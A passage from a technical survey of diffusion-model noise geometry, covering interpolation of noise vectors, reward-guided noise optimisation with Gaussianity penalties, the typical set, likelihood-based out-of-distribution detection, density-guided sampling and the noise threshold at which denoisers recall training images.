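| Between two: norm-aware optimisation | 62.1% | 46.0 |
| Between two: Bodin's rule | 67.4% | 38.9 |
| Average of 3 to 25: uncorrected | 0.3% | 310 |
| Average of 3 to 25: rescaled to length √d | 44.6% | 88.4 |
| Average of 3 to 25: norm-aware optimisation | 44.0% | 93.0 |
| Average of 3 to 25: Bodin's rule | 46.3% | 87.7 |

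Nearly all of the improvement comes from correcting the length, and the choice of correction matters much less. Part of the advantage of Bodin's rule over slerp may also come from where it places points along the path. For perpendicular vectors of equal length, the two methods follow the same arc and have the same midpoint, but a quarter of the way along, slerp is 22.5° from the nearer end and Bodin's rule is 18.4° from it. Pictures made from points nearer the ends should be closer to the original photographs and so easier to classify. Averages of 10 or 25 vectors often gave blurry or distorted pictures with every method.

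Norm-aware optimisation is an older method, introduced in 2023 by Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues in *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation*. They observed that diffusion models are trained on noise vectors with only a narrow range of lengths, so their method searches numerically for a path along which the lengths are as likely as possible. In Bodin's test this took 30 seconds per path, against a few milliseconds for the closed formulas. The method beat slerp in the original paper, but Bodin and colleagues suspect that those tests used too few inversion steps. Mixing the vectors that result from too few steps produces images that look like two photographs laid over each other. With a single inversion step, norm-aware optimisation did score highest on averages, with 57.7% classified correctly. The classifier can evidently recognise such overlaid images, even though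 they would not pass as photographs.

### The right length is not enough

For d = 16,384, a vector with 128 in one coordinate and zeros elsewhere has the right length but looks nothing like noise. The same is true of a vector of all 1s. Bodin and colleagues tried constant vectors of the most likely length in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3, and neither model produced a sensible image. When they rescaled real noise to exactly the same length, the images were fine.

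We can detect the problem using near-orthogonality, but not using the Gaussian density, which depends only on length. Real noise has a component of about 1 in size along any direction fixed in advance, including the direction in which all coordinates are equal. The constant vector has a component of 128 along that direction.

Checking the distribution of the coordinates is one way to catch such vectors. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test treats the d coordinates of one vector as d separate draws and measures the largest gap between their cumulative distribution and that of the bell curve. Bodin and colleagues applied it to vectors from inversion and found many that reproduced their photographs well but failed the test, and mixtures of these were often poor. Using only vectors that passed the test and reproduced their photographs avoided many of the bad mixtures.

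However, the test does not depend on the order of the coordinates. If we sort the values of a genuine noise vector from dark at the top of the picture to bright at the bottom, the sorted vector still passes. This limitation matters most when a program is designed to edit the vector.

### Optimising the vector for a reward

A *reward model* is a network trained to predict which pictures people like. If it scores each picture, the score is a function of the starting vector, and a program can raise the score by moving the vector along the gradient.

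These moves gradually leave the shell. A step of length s perpendicular to the vector adds s² to its squared length. Fifty steps of length 5, each perpendicular to the current vector, add 1,250 to a squared length of 16,384, which makes the vector about seven standard deviations too long. The gradient may also have a sizeable component along the vector itself. Noise is nearly orthogonal to fixed directions, but the gradient depends on the noise.

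Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, use a penalty based on the distribution of the length, following Samuel and colleagues. Up to a constant, the log-density of a length r is

(d − 1)·log r − r²/2.

Adding this to the reward pulls r towards √(d − 1), or 127.996 here. Near that value, the penalty for a vector that is δ too long or too short is about δ². Using the log-density of the vector itself would be a mistake because it would pull the vector towards zero.

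ReNO applies the method to one-step generators. Earlier programs differentiated through dozens of denoising steps and took 10 to 40 minutes per image. ReNO takes 50 gradient steps in 20 to 50 seconds, adds up the scores of four reward models, limits the size of each step and keeps the best image it finds. On GenEval, which checks the pictures with an object detector, the score rose from 0.49 to 0.62 for SD-Turbo and from 0.64 to 0.72 for FLUX-schnell, another fast generator. The detector was not part of the reward, so the gains are real improvements in following the prompt. In a user study, people preferred SD-Turbo's pictures with ReNO to those without it 77% of the time. The short run, the small steps and the mixture of rewards also limit the damage, so these results don't show how much the length penalty contributes.

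Pictures from different seeds also became more varied. Eyring and colleagues suggest that optimisation spreads the noise vectors further apart than random sampling does, but the variety must come mainly from something else. Independent vectors are already nearly perpendicular, and the typical distance between 50 vectors of a given length can be at most about 1% greater than between random ones.

A noise vector can satisfy a length penalty and still be very unlike a random one. If the score is the vector's component along one fixed direction, then random vectors have standard normal scores, and the best of a million would score about 4.9. On the sphere of radius 128, the highest score is 128, at the vector that points in that direction. This vector has a typical length but contains only the pattern that the reward favours. Real rewards aren't linear, but an optimiser can find similar shortcuts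 and produce pictures that score highly but look bad, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

### Testing for patterns

*Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (Hwang, Kim and Sung, 2025) demonstrates the weakness of the length penalty with a checkerboard as the starting vector. The checkerboard was still clearly visible after 10,000 optimisation steps, because rescaling the vector is enough to satisfy the penalty.

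Hwang and colleagues added a test of the power spectrum, which is flat on average for white noise because the Fourier transform's sine and cosine patterns are directions fixed in advance. After scaling, the magnitude at a typical frequency has a mean of √π/2, or 0.886. The test compares the averages of groups of 16 magnitudes with a target of 0.875. Making each magnitude as likely as possible would push them all to 0.71, the peak of their distribution, but real noise has much more spread.

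Their penalty removed the checkerboard, but perhaps not for the reason they give. They shuffle the coordinates at random before computing the spectrum, so the penalty averaged over all shuffles can't depend on how the values are arranged. A checkerboard therefore gets the same average score as a random arrangement of its values. The pattern probably disappears because each shuffle pushes the coordinates in a different random way. *The Typical Set of a High-Dimensional Gaussian Distribution* also shuffles for one of its penalties, but it computes the spectrum in the original order. It illustrates the need for such penalties with generated videos in which people blur or turn into vehicles.

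Chang, Lascheit and colleagues (2026), in *What Is It Like to Be a Noise?*, directly test how the noise values are arranged. Their penalty compares the joint distribution of neighbouring values with that of independent Gaussian pairs. It makes this comparison at three scales, each time averaging blocks of 2 by 2 values and doubling the result. Doubling keeps the variance of independent noise at 1, but positive correlation within a block increases it. The following results are for SDXL-Turbo, with the Aesthetic Score as the reward. The other two scores were not used in the optimisation and serve as a check.

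| Penalty | Aesthetic Score | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 5.44 | 0.82 | 22.5 |
| None | 7.98 | −0.95 | 18.6 |
| Length only | 6.63 | 0.19 | 19.8 |
| Hwang and colleagues | 5.86 | 0.73 | 21.4 |
| Chang and colleagues | 6.48 | 0.83 | 21.6 |

The length penalty reaches a slightly higher Aesthetic Score than Chang's but does much worse on the other two scores. Chang's penalty still misses some departures from noise. When the starting vector was a clean encoded picture instead of noise, some of the picture's large-scale structure remained, and the generated image was poor.

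### Projection and movement along the sphere

The reward can outweigh a penalty. Hwang and Sung (2026), in *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation*, replace the penalty with a projection. They divide the frequencies into blocks of 16 and define the set of vectors whose magnitudes in each block have the same sum and sum of squares as white noise has on average. At each step they use an exact formula to move both the gradient and the noise vector to the closest point in this set. This prevents the reward from concentrating the change in a few frequencies.

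Their main tests use FLUX-schnell, where d = 65,536. The comparison below includes only settings that didn't lower PickScore.

| Method | Steps | Aesthetic Score | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0 | 5.99 | – |
| ReNO's length penalty | 200 | 7.06 | 232 |
| Hwang and colleagues' 2025 penalty | 200 | 7.13 | 236 |
| Projection | 60 | 7.12 | 70 |
| Projection | 200 | 8.91 | 232 |

This is a large improvement, with no loss of diversity on two measures. Chang and colleagues compared their method with the 2025 penalty but not with the projection, so it is unclear which of the two 2026 methods is better.

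In real noise, the power in a block of 16 frequencies varies by about 25%, but the projection removes this variation. Over a million noise vectors, the lowest cosine between a vector and its projection was 0.988, so the projection can move real noise by about 15% of its length. *NoiseTilt* (2026) criticises the projection for altering noise that needed no correction, and penalties for guaranteeing nothing.

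Some rewards, such as a count of the objects in a picture, have no usable gradient, so a program can only try random changes and see which ones help. Chang and Ye (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment*, found that gradients estimated this way can push the vector off the shell and quickly ruin the picture, because a few dozen trials give little information about thousands of directions.

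Their method, ZeNOVA, moves the direction along the sphere and updates the length r separately. The length changes according to the slope of ReNO's penalty, (d − 1)/r − r, plus a small contribution from the reward and some random noise, so it fluctuates as it does in real noise instead of settling at one value. ZeNOVA estimates which way to move by trying vectors of the form √(1 − s²)·z + s·ε, where ε is fresh noise. The squared weights add up to 1, as in slerp, so the trial vectors have the right length even when s is large. The search starts with a large s, then reduces it, and occasionally jumps to an entirely new vector. Chang and Ye report that ZeNOVA achieved higher rewards than any other gradient-free method they tested, on both images and video.

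### Some starting vectors are better than others

These safeguards are all meant to keep the vector typical, but some typical vectors give better pictures than others. Eyring and colleagues cite earlier work that substantially improved results by generating pictures from several random vectors and keeping the one with the best score. Every candidate vector is drawn at random, so no penalty is needed to keep it typical.

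The general concentration-of-measure theorem allows large differences between seeds when the Lipschitz constant is large, and the constant for a generator followed by a reward model need not be small.

If scores were normally distributed, the best of 50 random vectors would average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, and each further gain would require many more trials. Hwang and Sung found that following the gradient did better than picking the best of many samples. *CARINOX* (2025) samples many candidates and also refines them with gradients.

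Noise vectors differ partly in the faint layout each already contains. Chang and colleagues optimised noise to correlate with a photograph, using no generator and adding a penalty to keep it noise-like. Three versions of Stable Diffusion then turned this noise into pictures with a layout similar to the photograph's. The same noise still gave good pictures with a different prompt. Noise can easily hide a small correlation. For d = 16,384, a cosine of 0.05 with the photograph is more than six times the typical value for random noise, yet the photograph's pattern accounts for only 0.25% of the noise's squared length.

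*It's Never Too Late* (2026) finds that optimisation mostly changes the lowest third of the noise's frequencies, which describe broad shapes, and that the values remain Gaussian. In the same study, starting from *pink noise*, which has extra power at low frequencies, made the pictures more diverse and only slightly worse at matching their prompts. The starting noise therefore does not have to be strictly white to produce good pictures, at least for the models tested, and a penalty that enforces whiteness may suppress useful changes.

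Most of this evidence concerns vectors that are good for a particular prompt. Whether some vectors are better for many prompts is a separate question. Chang and colleagues cite several studies of seed selection, including *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2025), which uses seeds judged reliable to improve pictures from prompts that combine several elements.

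## Probability density and typical samples

Penalties on the starting noise keep it away from the origin, even though a Gaussian's density is highest there. Density and typicality also conflict in finished images, since a model usually does not generate the images to which it assigns the highest density.

### The typical set

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but nobody will ever see it, because far more sequences have about 600 heads.

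Gaussian noise behaves the same way. At distance r from the origin, the log-density of a standard Gaussian is a constant minus r²/2. Since r² averages d, the log-density at the origin exceeds that of a typical sample by about d/2, which is 1,536 nats for d = 3,072. (One nat is a factor of e, so 1,536 nats is a factor of about 10^667.) The log-densities of random samples have a standard deviation of √(2d)/2, or about 39 nats, so the log-density at the origin is about 39 standard deviations above the average.

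Information theorists describe where the samples are with the *typical set*. The entropy H of a distribution is the average of −log p(x), where p is the density. The typical set contains the points x for which

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε,

where ε is a tolerance. For a standard Gaussian, the condition reduces to |r² − d|/2 ≤ ε. With ε set to three standard deviations, or 118 nats, this is the familiar shell.

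For a Gaussian, this condition depends only on a vector's length, so it has the same weakness as a length penalty on the starting noise. *The Typical Set of a High-Dimensional Gaussian Distribution* uses "typical" more broadly, for vectors that match all the aggregate statistics expected of noise.

The smallest region that holds nearly all the probability is a solid ball that includes the origin, whereas the typical set leaves out the ball's interior. Because the interior has almost none of the ball's volume, including it makes almost no difference to the samples. But it matters a great deal when a program has to decide whether a point with unusually high density is suspicious.

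### House numbers that score higher than the training data

A density model is a generative model that can also calculate the density of a given image, called the image's likelihood. One proposed use was *out-of-distribution detection*, which means recognising inputs unlike the training data. A program would reject any image with a low likelihood.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this can fail badly. They trained Glow, an invertible network that converts images into Gaussian noise, on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, then scored images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The scores are in bits per dimension, the negative log₂-likelihood divided by d, so a lower score means a higher likelihood.

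| Glow trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | one constant colour | 0.589 |
| SVHN | SVHN, test | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | FashionMNIST, test | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.833 |

The model trained on CIFAR-10 gives house numbers from SVHN a higher log-likelihood than CIFAR-10 test images, by an average of 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image. On average, it therefore assigns a house number about 10^994 times the density of a CIFAR-10 test image. The effect isn't symmetric, since a model trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods than house numbers.

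The same thing happened with a variational autoencoder and with PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, so the cause is not peculiar to Glow. Averaging five separately trained Glow models didn't help, and neither did stopping the training early. Glow's likelihood includes a factor for how much the network stretches space around the image, and this factor seemed to give the house numbers an advantage. But the house numbers still scored higher when Nalisnick and colleagues made the factor the same for every image.

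Their explanation was that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The two datasets have roughly the same average image, but SVHN's colour values have 11% to 21% lower variance, depending on the channel. Its images are therefore closer to the centre, where the density is higher. Greying the images, which brings them closer still, raised their likelihood further.

This predicts the right direction but too small a difference. In a Gaussian fitted to the training data, the log-density at even the densest point is only d/2 nats, or 0.72 bits per dimension, above the training images' average. Under the model, the house numbers are 1.0 bits per dimension above the training average and the constant image is 2.8 above it. The model's log-densities evidently vary much more than those of any Gaussian.

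### A test for typicality

The model trained on CIFAR-10 never generated anything like a house number. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues suggested that house numbers lie outside the model's typical set, just as the origin lies outside the Gaussian shell. Their test therefore rejects images whose likelihood is either too high or too low.

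The test averages −log p over a batch of M images and compares the result with an estimate of the entropy, the average of −log p over the training set. The tolerance is a threshold chosen so that about 1% of batches of the same size, drawn repeatedly from held-out images of the training kind, would exceed it. The table gives the share of batches that the test rejected with Glow as the model.

| Trained on | Tested on | 2 images | 10 images | 25 images |
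|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST (printed letters) | 8% | 69% | 100% |

The test works well in most cases on batches of ten or more images, but a filter for user uploads has to classify one image at a time. If the log-likelihoods of both datasets were normally distributed with equal spread, a rejection rate of 42% for pairs of house-number images would correspond to about 18% for single images.

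By the same calculation, the average log-likelihood of the house-number images is only 1.7 standard deviations from that of the CIFAR-10 images. The two averages are about 2,300 nats apart, so the log-likelihoods of individual CIFAR-10 images must have a standard deviation of very roughly 1,400 nats, compared with 39 nats for a Gaussian with the same number of dimensions.

Batches are much easier to test than single images because the average of −log p over many independent images approaches the entropy whatever the distribution. For a single image, −log p is close to the entropy only if it is a sum of many nearly independent parts, which is true of noise but apparently not of photographs. An ordinary t-test for a difference in average log-likelihood did about as well as the typicality test, rejecting 44% of the pairs of house-number images.

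Larger batches don't help when two datasets have the same average likelihood. With PixelCNN trained on clothing, the test rejected only 1% of batches of printed letters, even with 25 images per batch. For Glow trained on the CelebA face photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images were closer to the estimated entropy than held-out faces were. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected only about 20% of batches of 150 images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection. Nalisnick and colleagues wrongly attribute this last failure to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100, when the two have no categories in common.

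### Why simple images score so well

Part of the answer is an identity. Let P be the distribution of the training images, Q the distribution of the unfamiliar ones, and p the model's density. The average log-likelihood under P minus that under Q equals

[H(Q) − H(P)] + [KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p)],

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch. The second bracket is what a detector needs, since it is large when the model fits the unfamiliar images badly. The first bracket only compares how varied the two sets of images are, and it can have the opposite sign.

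A Glow model trained on house numbers uses 2.057 bits per dimension to encode them, which is a fair estimate of their entropy. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 uses 2.389, so its poorer fit adds roughly 0.33 bits per dimension, or 1,020 bits per image. But house numbers have about 4,300 bits less entropy per image than CIFAR-10 images, so the CIFAR-10 model still assigns them a higher density on average.

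The model can give house numbers a high density and never generate one, because density depends on volume as well as frequency. *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) considers a mixture of two classes of images with frequencies f₁ and f₂, each spread evenly over its own region with volume V₁ or V₂. The log-density in class i is log fᵢ − log Vᵢ. Volume grows exponentially with dimension, so in high dimensions it matters far more than frequency. With Glow's figures, a model that generated a house number once in 10^307 samples would give house numbers exactly the 2.389 bits per dimension in the table.

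In 2021, Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath offered a rival explanation, attributing the problem to estimation error rather than typical sets. If house numbers are impossible under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images, a perfect model would give them a density of zero, and any higher value is an estimation error. They also proved that no detector can do better than chance against every possible kind of unfamiliar data, so every detector needs some assumption about the data it will be given.

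The mixture suggests that the two explanations are more compatible than they sound. An error of one part in 10^307 is enough to produce the observed likelihoods. No dataset could reveal an error that small, and removing it would not noticeably lower the training loss. It may not even be an error, since the true frequency of house numbers could be extremely small rather than zero, and data can't settle that either.

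In *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020), Le Lan and Dinh argue that detection by density can fail even with a perfect model and in few dimensions, because density depends on the coordinates. Suppose we store the square root of each brightness value x instead of x. This multiplies the density by 2√x for every coordinate, which is 0.2 where the brightness is 0.01 and 1.6 where it is 0.64. In 3,072 dimensions, the change raises the density of an image with uniform brightness 0.64 relative to one with uniform brightness 0.01 by a factor of 8^3,072, or about 10^2,774. The images and the probability of any set of images stay the same. The typical set also depends on the coordinates, since its definition uses the density.

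This is a strong argument against treating density as a natural measure of strangeness, but it doesn't fully explain the house numbers. The PixelCNN in the 2018 experiments gave house numbers the higher scores even though it assigned probabilities to whole-number colour values, and a smooth change of coordinates doesn't affect those probabilities.

Hamidreza Kamkari and co-authors proposed a geometric explanation in 2024. If a model places a tiny amount of probability in a region that is very thin in many directions, the density there can still be enormous. Halving the thickness in 1,000 directions, with the probability held fixed, raises the log-density by 693 nats. Their method therefore combines the likelihood with an estimate of the local dimension, and treats a high likelihood in a region of low dimension as suspicious. This is close to the entropy explanation, since data that vary in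 fewer directions generally have lower entropy.

### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still regard likelihood alone as unreliable for this purpose. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) notes that recent methods use not only the image's density but also the model's latent representation and the mapping between the image and that representation. *DUO* (2026) combines two readouts from a diffusion model.

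Typicality is now used mainly as a baseline. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) benchmarks it on recordings of brain activity against plain likelihood and Density of States Estimation (DoSE), using the same flow matching model for all three. DoSE learns the usual range of several quantities jointly. Here they are the log-likelihood and the two terms that add up to it, the log-density of the corresponding noise vector and the total stretching of space along the path. DoSE can therefore flag a sample for an unusual combination of these values, even if its likelihood is ordinary.

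*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) starts from the identity above and changes its first bracketed term by raising the entropy of the unfamiliar data. It proves that this can systematically improve likelihood-based detection, and it reports improvements on ten pairs of datasets, including some where likelihood already worked well.

The problem seems to occur mostly with images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) tries to explain why it is rare in tabular data. One reason may be that differences in entropy add up over dimensions, and most tables have far fewer columns than an image has colour values.

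### Tracking density while sampling

A program can steer a diffusion model's sampler towards the images with the highest probability density, which makes it possible to see what they look like. To do this, the program first needs a way to compute the density of the sample as it develops.

A well-known method computes the log-density of samples from a deterministic sampler. The sampler moves every point with a velocity v. The density rises where nearby points move closer together, and the log-density of a moving sample changes at a rate of minus the divergence of v. Calculating the divergence takes a lot of computation because it requires derivatives of the network's output.

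Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, found a cheaper rule for samplers that add fresh noise. In coordinates where z = x + σε, a small random step that lowers σ² by Δ is

z_next = z + Δs + √Δ·ξ,

where s is the score and ξ is a standard Gaussian vector. To leading order, the log-density of the sample changes by

½Δ‖s‖² + √Δ·(s·ξ).

The two terms that contain the divergence cancel. One comes from the curvature of the log-density along the random move, and the other from the change in the noise level. The sampler already computes s and ξ, so tracking the density takes almost no extra computation. For example, if d = 3,072 and a step lowers σ by 1%, the score has length about √d/σ, so the log-density rises by about 31 nats, give or take 8.

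The rule is exact only for a perfect score. With a trained network, the result is too high on average, but it is still good enough for ranking images. Karczewski and colleagues compared it with the density from the deterministic method on 512 samples from each of two CIFAR-10 models and found correlations of 0.996 and 0.999.

### Cartoons and blurred photographs

To generate images of high probability density, Karczewski and colleagues run an ordinary sampler down to a chosen noise level and then stop adding fresh noise, so each later step moves z to z + Δs. An ordinary deterministic sampler moves half as far, to z + ½Δs.

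The effect is easy to calculate for a dataset with one image. The ordinary deterministic sampler keeps the remaining noise at a length of σ√d, on the shell for the current noise level. The high-density sampler shrinks it in proportion to σ². If the switch happens at σ = 1, then by σ = 0.5 the remaining noise has a length of 13.9 rather than 27.7, which raises the log-density by about 1,150 nats. As σ approaches zero, the gain approaches 1,536 nats, the difference in log-density between a typical noise vector and the origin.

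The procedure leads to the most probable clean image given the noisy one if the data are Gaussian, and approximates it otherwise. Karczewski and colleagues also derived an equation that follows the exact maximum, provided that the maximum moves smoothly as the noise level falls. But for CIFAR-10, each step would take at least 6,000 times as much computation as evaluating the score, and for 256-pixel images about 400,000 times as much.

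The approximation was good enough to find images with much higher density. On CIFAR-10, they compared its results with 512 ordinary samples at each of several noise levels, and none of those samples had a higher likelihood. On larger images of faces and churches, switching early, at high noise, gave nearly blank images, and switching late gave blurred photographs. Switching in between gave pictures that looked like cartoon drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons. Stable Diffusion 2.1 behaved similarly, even though it works on latents.

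The Gaussian case suggests why fine detail lowers an image's log-density so much. Replacing the image's component in any direction in which the data vary with its average raises the log-density by half a nat on average, however large or small the variance in that direction. Most of an image's directions describe fine detail. If we replace the components in 2,700 such directions out of 3,072 with their averages, the log-density rises by about 1,350 nats, though the picture keeps its broad shapes.

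Two experiments on photographs of faces support the link with detail. Blurring a photograph always raised its likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. Karczewski and colleagues also compared the likelihood with the size of the image as a PNG file, a rough measure of how much information it contains, and found a correlation of 97%. The sample was 192 images at each of seven strengths of blur, from none to extreme, so much of the correlation may come from the blurring. It could be considerably weaker among sharp photographs.

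The high-density sampler deliberately leaves the region covered by the network's training examples, since its samples contain less noise than the stated level. The cartoons may therefore partly reflect how the network extrapolates. This is less of a concern for the blurring experiment because it starts from real photographs and adds noise in the normal way.

Karczewski and colleagues conclude that a good sampler should avoid regions of very high density as well as very low density. The follow-up, *Devil is in the Details* (2025), uses density to control the level of detail in an image. It analyses *prior guidance*, which scales the starting noise slightly down or up, and finds that this works when score alignment holds. Roughly, score alignment means that raising the density of the starting noise also raises the density of the finished image. The paper demonstrates the effect on Stable Diffusion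 2.1.

The same paper introduces *density guidance*, which adjusts the sampler's path instead. It uses a rule from the 2024 paper. If we add a vector w to the velocity of a deterministic sampler, the log-density of the sample changes at an additional rate of w·s. Adding a multiple of s/‖s‖² therefore changes the log-density by a chosen amount. Staying among typical samples requires only a small adjustment. In 3,072 dimensions, changing the log-density of noise by 39 nats requires a displacement of about 0.7σ, which is the standard deviation of the noise vector's length.

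### How much photographs differ in density

The comparison with a Gaussian shell suggests that natural images might also have nearly equal log-densities. Guth and colleagues tested this with a network that directly estimates −log p for an image at any noise level.

Training such a network by its score alone can leave it unable to compare densities in separate regions, and concentration of measure makes this problem worse. Suppose the data are an equal mixture of two Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions, with standard deviations of 1 and 4. Nearly all samples lie close to radius 32 or radius 126. The network can learn the slope of the log-density near each radius, but almost no training examples lie between them, so it can't learn how much denser one shell is than the other.

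More noise makes the two shells overlap, so the missing information is available at higher noise levels. Guth and colleagues therefore train the network to match a second derivative-based target, the rate at which −log p changes with the noise variance σ². For a noisy image z, this rate is the average of

d/(2σ²) − ‖z − x‖²/(2σ⁴)

over the clean images x that could have produced it. The rate is zero when the squared length of the noise is exactly σ²d, so what the network has to learn is how far the squared length should be from that value, given z. At the highest noise level the distribution is almost Gaussian, and its known entropy fixes the remaining constant. They call the method *dual score matching*. In the example with two Gaussians it recovered the true densities, while ordinary score matching did not. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) has since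 extended it to noise that is stronger in some directions than in others.

They applied the method to 50,000 ImageNet test photographs in greyscale at 64 by 64 pixels, so d = 4,096. The densest photograph was about 10^14,000 times denser than the least dense, a range of about 32,000 nats. The expected range for 50,000 draws from a Gaussian in the same number of dimensions is about 380 nats.

The range depends on a few extreme images, but the whole distribution is wide. It has a long tail towards high densities and closely follows a Gumbel distribution, which usually describes the largest of many random numbers. The fitted curve has a standard deviation of about 3,800 nats, compared with 45 for the Gaussian. The photographs with the highest density show small objects on blank backgrounds, and those with the lowest are full of fine texture. Higher contrast lowers the density, while overall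 brightness has little effect. When Guth and colleagues changed photographs step by step to raise their density, the pictures generally became smoother, as they had under the high-density sampler.

Two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 images gave values within about 95 nats of each other, so the choice of training images can't account for the spread. But both networks could share a bias, and Guth and colleagues have no proof that a low training loss guarantees accurate densities. They warn that values for unfamiliar images may be unreliable. Their average likelihood on test images is comparable to that of other good models. The spread of roughly 1,400 nats inferred above for Glow, a different type of model trained on a different dataset (CIFAR-10), is also far larger than a Gaussian's.

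### One thin shell or many

Low-density photographs appear in the dataset only because there are so many possible ones that their total volume almost exactly offsets their low density. The random vector multiplied by either 0.5 or 1.32, depending on a coin toss, is a simple example. Its two shells are equally likely, but in 3,072 dimensions the log density is about 2,980 nats higher in the inner shell. Differences in contrast and texture probably have a similar effect among photographs.

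*Semiparametric energy-based probabilistic models* (2016) explains that if a system consists of independent parts whose number grows in proportion to its size, the spread of log p divided by the number of dimensions tends to zero. A spread that stays large means something couples the whole system together. The paper cites earlier arguments that the brightness patterns of natural images have this large spread, so the finding was not entirely new when Guth and colleagues measured it in 2025 with a far better model.

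The typical set is therefore a poor description of individual photographs. According to the fitted Gumbel curve, densities within the middle 95% of ImageNet photographs differ by a factor of up to about 10^6,500, compared with 10^77 for a Gaussian of the same dimension. A narrow band around the entropy would exclude most real photographs, but widening it to include them would also admit images of house numbers. Photographs with similar contrast and texture may still form something like a thin shell, but nobody in this debate has shown that they do.

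Guth and colleagues call their result a lack of concentration of measure. It is consistent with the general theorem, which only limits the variation of a function of Gaussian noise to about its Lipschitz constant. If a generator turns Gaussian noise into images like these, the log-density of its output, as a function of the noise, must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 3,800. The length of the noise that a diffusion model adds to an image remains stable.

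It does make the intrinsic dimension k harder to interpret. Guth and colleagues define an effective dimension for each image x and noise level σ as the average of

‖x − D(x + σε)‖²/σ²

over the noise ε, where D is the ideal denoiser. For data spread widely over a flat k-dimensional subspace, this equals k, since only the noise inside the subspace remains. For photographs, it varied over almost the whole range from 0 to 4,096 at the same noise level, and it did so for all σ from about 0.00003 to 0.1, with brightness between 0 and 1. (The lower end says little about photographs, because stored brightness values come in steps of 1/256.) Dense images had few effective dimensions, and heavily textured ones had nearly all 4,096.

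Using a single k for all natural images is therefore a considerable simplification. A heavily textured photograph with weak noise may have hardly any empty directions in which to measure the noise, so methods that rely on d − k such directions should be least accurate in that case.

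## Noise levels at which a denoiser recalls training images

A diffusion model that minimised its training loss perfectly would reproduce its training images and generate nothing new. The loss involves only those n images, so the best estimate for a noisy input z is their weighted average,

D(z) = w₁x₁ + … + w_n·x_n, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖z − xᵢ‖²/(2σ²)).

The weights add up to 1, and wᵢ is the probability that z came from image i. When one weight is close to 1, D(z) is nearly equal to that training image, and a sampler that keeps moving towards D(z) ends at the image.

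### When one image outweighs the others

Suppose we add noise to image i, so z = xᵢ + σε. Its squared distance from xᵢ is σ²‖ε‖², or about σ²d. If image j is at a distance g from image i, then

‖z − xⱼ‖² = σ²‖ε‖² + g² + 2σgξ,

where ξ is the component of ε along the line between the two images, a standard normal number. Near-orthogonality keeps the last term small. The first term is the same for both images, so it cancels in the ratio of their weights:

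wⱼ/wᵢ = exp(−g²/(2σ²) − (g/σ)ξ).

The logarithm of the ratio therefore has mean −g²/(2σ²) and standard deviation g/σ.

A gap of 10 is about a quarter of the typical distance between two CIFAR-10 images. For this gap, the logarithm is −50 ± 10 at σ = 1. Image j typically has e^(−50), or 2 × 10^(−22), times the weight of image i, and it has the larger weight about three times in ten million. At σ = 10 the logarithm is −0.5 ± 1, so image j typically has 0.61 times the weight of image i, and it has the larger weight 31% of the time.

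The dimension d no longer appears explicitly. At σ = 1 and d = 3,072, the squared length of the noise fluctuates by about 78, almost as much as the squared gap of 100, but this fluctuation changes both squared distances equally. Dimension still matters because the distances between images grow roughly as √d.

In a large training set, the weights of the images other than image i add up. If each has a typical weight of e^(−g²/(2σ²)) relative to image i, about e^(g²/(2σ²)) of them together match the weight of image i. Some happen to lie in the direction of the noise and have much larger weights, which lowers the exponent but doesn't remove it. Since g² grows in proportion to d, the number of images needed grows exponentially with d.

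### The collapse threshold

Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, calculated the noise level at which a single image takes over, which they call the collapse. One of their arguments compares volumes. The noisy versions of one training image fill a shell with a volume of about (2πeσ²)^(d/2). If the data are Gaussian with variance s² in every direction, the noisy versions of all possible images fill a volume of about (2πe(s² + σ²))^(d/2). At high noise the n shells have more than enough volume to fill this region, so they overlap and many training images could have produced the same z. The collapse happens when the two volumes are equal, at n = (1 + s²/σ²)^(d/2), or

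σ_c = s/√(n^(2/d) − 1).

With d = 3,072 and s = 0.5, the threshold is 7.4 for 1,000 images and 5.9 for 50,000. Lowering it to 0.1 would take about 10^2173 images.

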